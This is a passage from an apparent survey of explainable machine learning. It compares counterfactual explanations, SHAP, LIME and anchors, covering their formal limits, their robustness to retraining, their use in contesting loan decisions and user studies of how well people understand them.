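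The loss is zero once a counterfactual is far enough past the decision boundary, so it does not push the counterfactual further. The last term rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a table of similarities K. The entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals at a distance t from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + t)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3.

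Users can restrict the range of a feature or fix its value, so that no counterfactual changes a person's race, for example. Without such restrictions, some of the counterfactuals that Mothilal and colleagues generated changed race or gender. These counterfactuals were useless as advice, but they showed that the models relied on these features.

DiCE suits the applicant who meets none of the three conditions, since it could suggest pairing a higher income with either a clean record or a long account. It is less suitable for R, who needs only a higher income. Any other counterfactual for R has to add unnecessary changes, such as a clean record, and R could wrongly conclude that the second option is safer or that the payment matters. Mothilal and colleagues reduce this problem with a later step that removes unnecessary changes, but the two counterfactuals may then be identical.

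Readers can also learn more about the model from a varied set of counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues classified new cases near the original input by giving each the label of the closest example in the set. This was about as accurate as LIME's surrogate, although LIME is designed to imitate the model in that region.

### Which counterfactual the reader gets

Two counterfactual methods can recommend different changes for the same prediction of the same model. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets, with two models per dataset and 200 cases per model. In one case, from American census data, the model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. One method changed only her capital gains, from nothing to $8,614. Another changed her age to 17, her marital status to married, her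 race to black and her birthplace to Hong Kong.

The researchers then asked how much control someone would have if they could choose among the ten explanations. On average, such a person could find an explanation that left out a given feature 99.6 percent of the time, and one that included it 62 to 63 percent of the time. A lender could use this freedom to hide that its model relies on sex or race.

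The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds because short explanations leave out most features anyway. The shortest in the study changed only about 15 percent of the features, so that method alone would let a user leave out about 85 percent, even if all ten methods largely agreed. The second figure is a better measure of disagreement. It was 36 to 37 percent among methods that search only for small changes, and 58 to 59 percent among those also designed to produce realistic cases. It was higher in the second group mainly because those methods' explanations change more features.

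A counterfactual can still conceal what a model relies on, because it is weak evidence about any feature it leaves out. When Wachter and colleagues explained low predicted grades for two black law students, the counterfactuals changed the students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race had no effect, since it describes only one of the ways to change a prediction.

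Counterfactuals that disagree can all be correct, because each describes an input that gets a different prediction. Brughmans and colleagues want decision-makers to disclose which method they used and why. They would prefer the person affected to choose among the explanations, but worry that too many would overwhelm people. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders have another reason to limit the number, because an outsider with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the model.

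### Changes that are impossible or unrealistic

A counterfactual may be close to the original input and still describe a case that could not exist. Searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same as searching for an adversarial example, an input with a tiny, often invisible change that makes a model misclassify it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this similarity and warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for photographs and other data with a complicated structure until researchers could describe what real inputs look like.

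Most replies add restrictions to the search, such as DiCE's fixed features or CEM's autoencoder. But a restricted search can return a realistic counterfactual even when an absurd one would fool the model just as easily, which hides a weakness of the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. During training, the method generates counterfactuals for some of the training cases and penalises the model if they look different from real cases with the desired outcome. It also trains the model to correctly classify half-finished counterfactuals, which serve as adversarial examples.

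People can't change some features, such as their age. For these, the method ignores any mismatch between the counterfactual and the real cases, so the model relies more on the features that people can change. The table compares the resulting neural networks with ordinary ones on four real datasets. "Distance" is the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases with the desired outcome. "Distribution" is how much the counterfactuals as a group differ from the real cases. "Cost" is the size of the change a person needs when an age variable is fixed.

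| Data | Distance | Distribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0% | −34% | −4% |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% |

The changes in distance and cost for the census data are too small to be statistically significant. Over all nine datasets, including four artificial ones and one of handwritten digits, the average reductions were 15.6 percent for distance, 25.3 percent for distribution and 18.5 percent for cost. The average reduction for distribution is 37 percent without the digits, whose result is almost pure noise (an increase of 70 percent with a standard error of 218).

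These are solid gains in realism, but the effect on the size of the required changes is harder to predict. For credit card customers, realistic counterfactuals required larger changes than before. The required changes shrank most on Give Me Some Credit, but the new model was more sensitive to age there than the ordinary one, so reduced reliance on age cannot explain the improvement. The method requires the lender to retrain its model, and it works only for models that gradient methods can train.

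### Acting on a counterfactual

The definition by Wachter and colleagues changes some features and holds the rest constant, but in practice one action can affect several features. Suppose a lender adds 5,000 to an applicant's income for every year in the current job and approves totals of at least 60,000. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has worked in the same job for three years has a total of 55,000, so the counterfactual is 5,000 more income. If the applicant then takes a new job that pays 10,000 more, the years of employment reset to zero and the total falls to 50,000, which is further from approval. Another year in the old job would have brought the total to 60,000, even without a raise.

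Barocas and colleagues use this conflict between income and length of employment to show that features do not correspond neatly to actions. The applicant had no reason to stay in the old job, because the counterfactual did not mention length of employment. An explanation that lists only what to change can omit things that must stay as they are.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) proposes searching for actions instead of nearby inputs. It treats each action as an intervention, which changes one feature directly and others through its effects, and looks for the smallest intervention that leads to approval. The paper also shows that adding causal knowledge only after choosing the nearest counterfactual is not enough, because the resulting actions may still be impossible or take more effort than necessary. However, the explainer has to know how the features affect each other, and lenders seldom do.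 Mothilal and colleagues use a method that needs less causal knowledge. They filter out counterfactuals that break a known causal rule, such as one in which a person gains a degree but becomes younger.

Barocas and colleagues identify further assumptions behind this kind of advice. One is that the decision has nothing to do with the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. Another is that the model is monotonic, meaning that increasing a favourable feature never reduces an applicant's chances. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, an applicant who follows the advice to stay longer can end up in the less favoured group. A third is that there are only two outcomes. A counterfactual may show an applicant how to get a loan at a high interest rate, and the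 applicant may never learn that a different change would have led to a lower rate. The lender chooses which change to present and could pick the one that is more profitable for it.

### Advice that fails after retraining

Earning more or paying off a debt can take months, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested how often counterfactuals still hold after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals with several methods, and checked them against 200 altered versions of each network. The alterations included a new random starting point, resampled or additional training data, wrong labels, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights.

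Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid on the altered networks in 68 percent of cases for breast cancer data, 60 percent for wine quality, 59 percent for diabetes and 52 percent for HELOC, a set of applications for home equity loans. Even the most disruptive change, retraining on resampled data, altered an average of only 4.9 percent of ordinary predictions. The counterfactuals failed far more often because they lie next to the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the prediction.

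Robust methods look for counterfactuals that are less likely to become invalid when the model changes. RobX, for example, adds small random changes to a candidate and checks whether the model's score stays high and steady. If not, it moves the candidate towards a nearby training case that passes this test. The table gives the results for HELOC. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in MADs.

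| Method | Survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 |

RobX was the most reliable method on all four datasets, with survival rates of 99.9 percent or more. On HELOC, its recommended changes were two to three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. An applicant told to earn 45,000 will still qualify if a bank later raises its income requirement from 40,000 to 42,000, but some applicants will have earned thousands more than they needed to.

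APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off, since on HELOC it required the smallest changes of any method and still did well. It comes with a statistical guarantee against small random changes to a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11 percent survived retraining from a new random starting point. A bank could truthfully call its advice robust because of this guarantee, although most of it would fail at the next ordinary update. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore want researchers to test all methods against the same set of model changes and report each kind separately. Their test covers only numerical data and does not check whether people could carry out the suggested changes.

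Other researchers give the user more control or more room for error. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator on the predictions of many plausible models. The user sets the minimum average probability that these models must assign to the desired outcome, and can raise it for safer advice without retraining. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some methods compute a whole region of valid counterfactuals, which helps people who can't hit an exact value. Others produce a set of actions with a guaranteed probability of remaining valid.

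The law could avoid the technical problem by treating a counterfactual as a promise, a proposal that Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan, whatever its current model predicted. This would move the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender, which is better placed to foresee it. The rule would also give lenders a reason to offer cautious counterfactuals, or to offer none unless the law required them.

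### Explaining a decision and advising how to reverse it

A counterfactual can be excellent advice but a poor explanation of the decision. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.04 below the cut-off after the model subtracts 0.30 for age and 0.05 for card debt. The counterfactual is to repay the card debt, which is true and useful, but it suggests that the applicant was refused over something within their control. An applicant who knew about the deduction for age might want to challenge the model instead of repaying the debt.

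Barocas and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from the principal reasons that American lenders disclose. Principal reasons are meant to justify a decision, so they should include whatever counted most, even if the applicant can never change it. Because counterfactuals are meant to guide future action, they should focus on what is easiest to change. An important feature that the applicant cannot change can therefore be the best one to give as a principal reason and the worst to use in a counterfactual.

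Good advice also requires knowledge that a lender usually lacks, such as whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to university. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because a lender that collected this information to respect people's choices would invade their privacy.

Checking a decision for errors requires much less. If the bank has recorded R's income as 30,000 when it is really 43,000, R can see from the counterfactual "you would have qualified with an income of 40,000" that the mistake decided the outcome. The method treats the features as independent, which does no harm here because correcting the figure changes nothing else about R. Wachter and colleagues defended their simple approach partly on these grounds. The same counterfactual would be much less reliable as career advice, because a change of job could alter other features along with R's income.

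## What each kind of explanation lets a reader conclude

A loan model refuses applicant R, who has a low income, a missed payment and a long-standing account. Suppose R asks whether the missed payment contributed to the refusal. SHAP gives it a contribution of −0.042, and LIME with a flat kernel gives it −0.25, so R could conclude from either that it did some harm. But the anchor is "low income" alone, and the counterfactual changes only the income, so R could conclude from either of these that the missed payment did no harm.

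The missed payment did no harm to R's own application, because clearing it would not change the decision, whether or not R's income rose.

### Irrelevant features with non-zero contributions

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang use cases like this to make a general objection to SHAP, which they first raised in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. R's only minimal sufficient set is the low income, so the missed payment and the long account are irrelevant to the refusal. An irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in a sufficient set keep theirs.

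One example model has four yes-or-no features and works like an alarm that sounds only if the system is on and exactly one of three sensors detects something. Suppose the system is on and all three sensors are quiet. The quiet sensors are enough to keep the alarm silent, so the on-off switch is irrelevant. Yet SHAP gives the switch a contribution of +0.172 and each sensor only −0.120. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there are models and cases in which an irrelevant feature's contribution is at least as large as every other feature's.

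Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP can also give a relevant feature a contribution of 0. Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. Fixing the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but fixing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two effects, which cancel, so the first input gets 0 and the second gets +0.25.

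Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such errors are by examining all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases, but this happened in at most a tenth of all cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest contribution in about one case in 630. Most of these functions are also nothing like a model that a bank would train. In the loan model, six of the eight kinds of applicant have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero contribution, but it never outranks a relevant one.

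SHAP's defenders can reply that a contribution averaged over a population measures something different. A feature's Shapley value has to be 0 only if the feature adds nothing to any set of other features. For someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, a missed payment lowers the expected score from 0.375 to 0.25, so it should get a negative contribution. Sarpong and Commey hold more generally that contributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question.

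The alarm example gives this reply some support. One sensor could set off the alarm, but only if the system is on. The switch is therefore irrelevant to the silence but determines how easily the silence could end. Similarly, R's long account is the reason a higher income alone would lead to approval.

The reply shows that SHAP's numbers are coherent, but they still don't answer R's question well. R knows about the low income and wants to know what mattered given that fact, and it is wrong to read −0.042 as harm done to this application.

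### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the value function. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. With this function, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, so R's low income gets 1 and the other two features get 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had earlier proposed several value functions to fix the same problem.

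Applicant P meets all three conditions and has two minimal sufficient sets: income with payment record, and income with account age. The three conditions can be added in six orders. Income completes a sufficient set in four of them, and payment record and account age do so in one each. The corrected scores are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the other two.

These scores have no signs, so a reader cannot tell which features helped and which hurt. They can also be identical for people in different situations. An applicant who meets none of the conditions also gets 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although a low income alone guarantees refusal and a sufficient income alone does not guarantee approval. Amoukou and Brunel report the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature, and this does differ between the two applicants. It is 1, 1/2 and 1/2 for P, and 1/2 for every feature of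 the other applicant.

nuSHAP, the tool that estimates the corrected scores, samples the orders in which features are added. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of inputs. A set passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction. If an applicant earns exactly 31,417 and nobody else in the sample does, income passes automatically, so a high score may reflect only a gap in the sample.

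Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. They concluded that the results had essentially no correlation, but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.00 for handwritten digits, 0.37 for census incomes and 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers.

### How sufficient sets and changes determine each other

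Rules and counterfactuals are more closely related to each other than either is to a contribution list. A minimal contrastive set is a set of features that can reverse the prediction if they change while the others stay the same, and it contains no smaller set that can do so. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. Marques-Silva and Huang report that Ignatiev and three co-authors proved in 2020 that the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal contrastive sets are each other's minimal hitting sets.

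| Applicant | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| R | {income} | {income} |
| P | {income, payment}, {income, account} | {income}, {payment, account} |
| Meets no condition | {income}, {payment, account} | {income, payment}, {income, account} |

For P, {income, payment} shares income with the first contrastive set and payment with the second. The combination {income, account} also shares a feature with each set, and no other minimal combination does.

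If the values of some features guarantee approval, any change that reverses the decision must alter at least one of those features. Conversely, if every possible reversal alters at least one feature in a set, holding that whole set fixed rules out every reversal and so guarantees approval.

Someone who has all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other. A single set gives much less information. From {income, payment} alone, P learns that any refusal would require a change to the income or the payment record, but does not learn whether the payment record could change without causing a refusal.

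Sometimes one kind of set describes a decision far more briefly than the other. Suppose a model has 20 conditions in ten pairs and approves anyone who meets at least one condition in each pair. An applicant who meets all 20 has 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because there are two ways to choose from each pair, but only ten minimal contrastive sets, one for each pair. Ten counterfactuals would describe the approval completely, while one rule would give only one of the 1,024 reasons for it.

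The duality holds only for exact sets, so it does not apply to anchors that allow exceptions. A nearest counterfactual may also differ from a minimal contrastive set, because under some distance measures small changes to two features are closer than a large change to one, even if the large change alone would change the prediction.

These sets can also be used to test contribution lists. For each of the eight kinds of applicant in the loan model, the feature with the largest SHAP contribution (or either feature, if two tie) guarantees the decision by itself, can reverse it if changed alone, or does both. It does both for three kinds of applicant, can only reverse the decision for four, and only guarantees it for one.

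### Predicting the effect of a change

Readers cannot reliably predict from a contribution list alone what would happen if a feature changed, though many use it that way. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has either a sufficient income or both a clean record and a long account. It refuses R too, and LIME with a flat kernel produces the same list for both refusals: −0.75 for the low income, −0.25 for the missed payment and +0.25 for the long account. Yet clearing the missed payment would get R a loan only from the second lender.

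SHAP does distinguish these two lenders, giving the missed payment a contribution of −0.042 for the first and −0.292 for the second. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP has the same weakness once models are flexible enough. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the contributions add up. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

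Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls as income increases slightly, and has some procedure for guessing this from the list. Let the sensitivity be the lowest chance of a correct guess over all models whose score rises in a particular way, and the specificity the lowest chance over all models whose score falls in a particular way. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

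A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so no procedure can guarantee a better result than guessing.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the background data include values outside the small range of changes that interests the reader. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with many kinds of behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly.

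A model that uses only income shows why the theorem holds. If it gives an applicant who earns 30,000 a score of 0.4 and the average score is 0.6, completeness makes income's contribution −0.2. The contribution depends only on those two scores, so it is −0.2 whether an income of 31,000 would raise or lower the applicant's score. Two models can also give the same scores to everyone who earns between 25,000 and 35,000 but give this applicant different contributions, because they score richer people differently and so have different averages.

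SHAP has both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that having both does not protect against wrong conclusions about the effect of a change. Some later papers misdescribe this result. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties together, and Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem also applies to a single fixed model, unlike Caraker and colleagues' own theorem, which is about rankings that should survive retraining.

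A method that can't offer a guarantee for every possible model may still work well on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical performance. For random models from one simple family of polynomials, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction of change between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. On 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether contributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They changed features by up to a tenth of their range.

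SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and two methods based on gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, though not on the images. This result doesn't justify using LIME as people usually run it, because its altered copies came from a narrow region around each case, and the standard software's default for tables is much less local.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria did not affect the measured benefit of a treatment. That conclusion does not follow, because opposite effects can cancel and leave a value near zero.

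Their alternative is to change the input and check the model's output. For ten features that may change together, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful effect more than 90 percent of the time, if the output cannot change too quickly as the features change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant asking about one particular change needs only one query.

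### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other cases. Suppose R knows that the lender uses some yes-or-no rule based on the three conditions. The rule could approve or refuse each of the eight combinations of conditions, so 256 rules are possible. The refusal rules out half of them, and each explanation rules out more.

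| What R knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| The refusal | 128 |
| The refusal and the counterfactual "a sufficient income" | 64 |
| The refusal and the anchor "low income", with no exceptions | 16 |
| The refusal and LIME's list with a flat kernel | 2 |
| The refusal and SHAP's list | 1 |

SHAP's list identifies the lender's whole rule, provided R knows that all eight combinations are equally common. To work out the rule from the list, R would have to calculate the SHAP list for each of the 128 candidate rules. The counterfactual eliminates the fewest candidate rules, but R can act on it immediately.

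Günther and colleagues extend this idea to infinite sets of possible models. Among the models consistent with what the reader already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree, they compare those that fit the prediction with those that also fit the explanation. An explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the second group can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the first. An explanation that rules out a few models is therefore uninformative if the remaining ones can still produce every pattern.

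| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with independent filling | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, differentiable functions | trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

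A deep tree can isolate any finite number of cases in tiny regions and give each its own prediction. SHAP's contributions for an applicant depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. The tree's predictions for other people can therefore change without changing those contributions. The cases that are exceptions to an anchor rule can also change while the rule's precision stays the same. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of regions, so matching the explanation restricts its predictions for other inputs.

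An anchor without exceptions fixes the prediction for everyone it covers. This is a strong reason to use the exact rules that logic solvers produce, even though they are long. If a counterfactual is the closest one, every input closer to the applicant gets the original prediction. Most search methods find a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so they don't guarantee this. A reader can still learn something from such a counterfactual by knowing the model's score for it and a limit on how fast the score can change (a Lipschitz bound). Together, these give a distance around the counterfactual within which every input gets the same prediction as the counterfactual.

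Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. The negative results for SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, and those for anchors do too if the rules do not overlap. These results hold even when the provider is honest and calculates everything exactly.

The definition of an informative explanation counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A decision tree could treat very similar applicants very differently, but a bank might know from experience that its models rarely do. An explanation that is uninformative under this definition can therefore still be good evidence. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability for later work.

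The positive results also show only that an explanation rules something out, which may be very little if the tree has a million regions. They don't show that a reader will draw the right conclusion. Létoffé and colleagues' two-input model is a tree of depth two, the kind for which SHAP is informative, yet SHAP gives its only relevant feature a contribution of 0. Günther and colleagues accordingly treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, and suggest that whoever provides an explanation should also disclose how complex the model is or how stable its predictions are for nearby inputs.

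### Contesting a decision

A person who contests a loan refusal has to show that this particular decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors cannot show this, even when combined with correct intuitions about how lending should work.

Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns 39,900, and a counterfactual explanation shows that an income of 40,000 would have led to approval. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If that is right, the model has made a mistake, but the mistake could be approving the person who earns 40,000. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's score. If larger loans are riskier and LIME's surrogate fits well, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must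 be wrong, though the errors may be too small to change any decision. Nearly every model makes some errors, so this kind of evidence gives the bank little reason to reverse the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight with a lender that takes its own standards seriously. One is disagreement among models that the lender could equally well have used. If 70 of 100 such models reject an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 are wrong whatever the correct decision is, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. This is a good reason for a human to review the case but a weaker reason to approve the loan, since the majority may be right.

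Another kind of evidence is an error in the recorded data that, if corrected, would change the decision. A counterfactual can expose such an error if it happens to mention the wrong value, but Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider it an inefficient way to look for one. Suppose the bank's records show an applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a new account. The missed payment is correct, but the applicant actually has a sufficient income and an old account, and with the correct data the model would have approved the loan. The bank's counterfactual is "a sufficient income and a clean record". The applicant notices the mistake about the income but does not complain, because they accept that the missed payment would still lead to a refusal.

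This applicant needed to see the recorded data and to try the correct values. Both papers recommend letting people query the model a limited number of times. The limit protects the lender, since eight queries would be enough to reveal the whole loan model.

The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts that were not part of the model's input. If a school's software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student can produce dated drafts that show how the essay developed. No explanation of the software's output would have mentioned the drafts, because they were not among the model's input features.

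### Debugging a model

These limits matter less to a developer looking for faults. Günther and colleagues accept that an uninformative explanation can be a useful heuristic for debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The developer can treat the explanation as a lead and check it. For example, the test on new web pages established the newsgroup classifier's fault, and would have done so even if LIME's lists had come from an unreliable method.

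A list of feature contributions that shows nothing suspicious is harder to check, because it gives the developer no particular test to run. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, using the size of a SHAP contribution to judge whether a neural network's output was sensitive to a feature was usually little better than guessing. To find out whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects a model's prediction, a developer should change the watermark and see whether the prediction changes.

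## Experiments with people

A reader may misunderstand an explanation, forget it or trust it too much, even if it contains enough information to answer their question. Researchers have tested this by giving people different kinds of explanation and comparing what they do next.

### What an experiment can measure

One objective measure is how well people can predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020) test this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, participants study some explained cases and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of it. An auditor needs the first skill, while an applicant who wonders how a higher income would change the output needs the second.

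Other experiments test whether people make better decisions with an explanation than with the model's output alone, or whether they notice that a model is faulty, as in LIME's test with wolves and huskies. Researchers also record how long people take and ask how satisfied they are. Most user studies rely on such self-reports, as van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating XAI*.

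An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Someone who has seen the anchor "low income" for applicant R can quickly and correctly predict that anyone else with a low income will be refused. But the anchor doesn't help them predict the outcome for applicants whose income is not low, and it gives them no reason to question the threshold of 40,000. An explanation that people find satisfying can also lead to worse decisions, if they accept a wrong prediction because of it.

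Explanations can improve people's decisions without improving their understanding. Suppose a system recommends one of two options and is right two-thirds of the time, and explanations make people follow it 12 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. Their overall accuracy gains 8 points from the correct recommendations and loses 4 from the wrong ones, so it rises by 4 points, although they are no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. To detect this, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations and count those cases separately.

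### LIME against anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with anchors in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students worked with the census data on incomes and the records of people released from prison. For each dataset, they looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted the output for ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and for another ten after seeing a second. Students who used LIME for one dataset used anchors for the other. The students also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs, before and after seeing an explanation.

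LIME's lists had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions. The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, precision is the percentage of answers that were right, and "answered" is the percentage of cases in which students gave an answer.

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors |
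|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Income | 2 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Re-arrest | 1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | 2 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| First photograph | 1 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second photograph | 1 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered, and they mostly recognised when an anchor did not apply. They averaged between 4 and 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 38 seconds for students with LIME.

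For the first photograph, LIME's list, which doesn't indicate where it applies, made students more confident but not more accurate. Without explanations, they answered 39.8 percent of the questions, and 61.5 percent of those answers were right. With LIME, they answered 71.5 percent, and a slightly smaller share were right.

However, precision ignores the cases that people leave unanswered. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives a rough share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After one explanation on the income data, this was about 61 percent with LIME and 43 percent with anchors, but students with LIME were wrong in another 28 percent of cases and those with anchors in none. After two explanations, the shares were 71 percent with LIME and 54 percent with anchors, and both groups were wrong in about 8 percent of cases. Students with LIME predicted a larger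 share correctly in all six rows, but usually also made more errors. Anchors are therefore better for someone who would rather make no prediction than a wrong one.

The samples were small. Each figure for the income and re-arrest data comes from about 13 students and 130 test cases, so the 98 percent precision for anchors on the re-arrest data is based on roughly 32 answers. LIME's precision on the same data fell from 98 to 73 percent after a second explanation, but this may partly be noise.

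Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME, but they too did better with anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. However, the researchers had developed both methods and used the study to introduce anchors, the newer one. Letting students decline to answer also suited anchors.

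### Forcing people to answer

Hase and Bansal changed the design in several ways. Participants had to make a prediction for every case. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so nobody could do well by guessing the true answer instead of the model's. The researchers also measured each person's accuracy on the same cases before and after the explanations, so that any improvement would come from the explanations and not from seeing more examples.

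The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Together they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses about two neural networks, one for the census incomes and one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Besides LIME and anchors, the study tested a path of small edits leading to a counterfactual, and a "prototype", a typical case that the input resembles. A fifth group saw all four kinds of explanation together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

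| Explanation | Incomes | Reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Path to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these 20 changes, only those for LIME on incomes and prototypes in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The margins of error are between 8 and 13 points, so the other methods could still have useful effects. The gap of about 6 points between LIME and anchors on incomes is well within the uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that LIME is better there.

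One film review shows how explanations can fail in a counterfactual test. The model had classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the altered version replaced this word with "teary" and made two other changes. The anchor was "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME listed all three changed words but gave them weights below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would not have expected the changes to matter, but the prediction became negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after the explanations, and no method helped.

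Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them the reasons for the prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 5.4 for incomes and 4.8 for reviews. The combination of all four methods came second on both, although it raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict correctly. For incomes, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

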